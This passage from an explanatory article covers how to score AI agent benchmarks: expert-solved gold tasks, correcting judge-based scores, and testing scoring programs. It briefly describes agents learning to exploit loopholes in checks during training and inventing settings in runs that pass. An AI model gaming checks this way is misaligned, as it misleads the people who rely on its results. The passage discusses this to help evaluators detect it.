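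Experts should still solve a few of the tasks on which every agent failed the check, because otherwise nobody would notice false failures. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for ranking language models by combining people's preferences between pairs of answers with a judge's predictions. If the chance of asking people about some pair of models falls towards zero, that pair's win rate can no longer be estimated with the usual precision, because even a good judge can't reproduce individual preferences perfectly.

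### Choosing the scoring by purpose

A developer doesn't need a ranking or expert solutions for debugging. The execution check finds the runs that crashed, and the log usually shows where. The developer needs evidence only that most of the reported failures are real, and reading a few dozen of them is enough to establish that. Runs that passed also need occasional reading, in case the agent invented settings. The Masked sub-problems are also useful for debugging.

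Choosing between two agent designs requires a few hundred tasks, with both versions attempting the same ones. Whether the raw check scores are enough depends on how the designs differ. A new way of shortening long outputs may leave the kinds of failure unchanged, so $f$ is about equal for both versions. An instruction never to give up probably raises $f$, and the raw scores would then favour the new version whether or not it was better. Developers can check whether $f$ differs by scoring both versions on the same 50 or so expert-solved tasks. A team that does this every week should add new solutions from time to time to avoid overfitting.

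Training can tolerate some noise in the check, but not a loophole that the agent can learn to exploit. Because the agent changes as it learns, a value of $f$ measured before training is weak evidence about the trained agent. Developers should therefore keep some expert-solved tasks out of training and score each checkpoint on them. If the share of attempts passing the check keeps rising while the gold score stays flat, the agent is learning to pass the check without getting better at the tasks.

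A published ranking has to meet the highest standard, and both *SUPER* and *AstaBench* rely on expert-solved tasks for theirs. A ranking based on generated tasks could be acceptable if it used corrected scores and reported their uncertainty. Arawjo warns against ever running significance tests on a judge's uncorrected scores, and found in simulations that such tests can produce many false positives even when the judge agrees closely with people.

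Sargent and colleagues report the uncertainty as a range of possible ranks for each model, based on which other models are clearly better or worse. The ranges can be very wide. In October 2026, the range for the top model on LMArena's mathematics leaderboard was 1st to 29th.

The gold answers behind a published ranking also need testing, since any error in them goes straight into the corrected scores. *Veritas* (2026), which has language models write scoring programs for agent tasks, uses a benchmark's official scoring program as its standard only after tests such as these:

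1. The program accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some candidate solutions and rejects others.
3. If one of its checks is deleted, at least one candidate exposes the gap.
4. A person reviews every verdict that contradicts what the candidate was designed to show.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

Wang and colleagues tested each of DeployBench's 51 scoring programs on a separately built reference setup, on a fresh virtual machine, and every program accepted the setup. Publishers of a ranking based on a sample of generated tasks could run the same check on each task that experts solved, with little extra work, because the reference solutions already exist.
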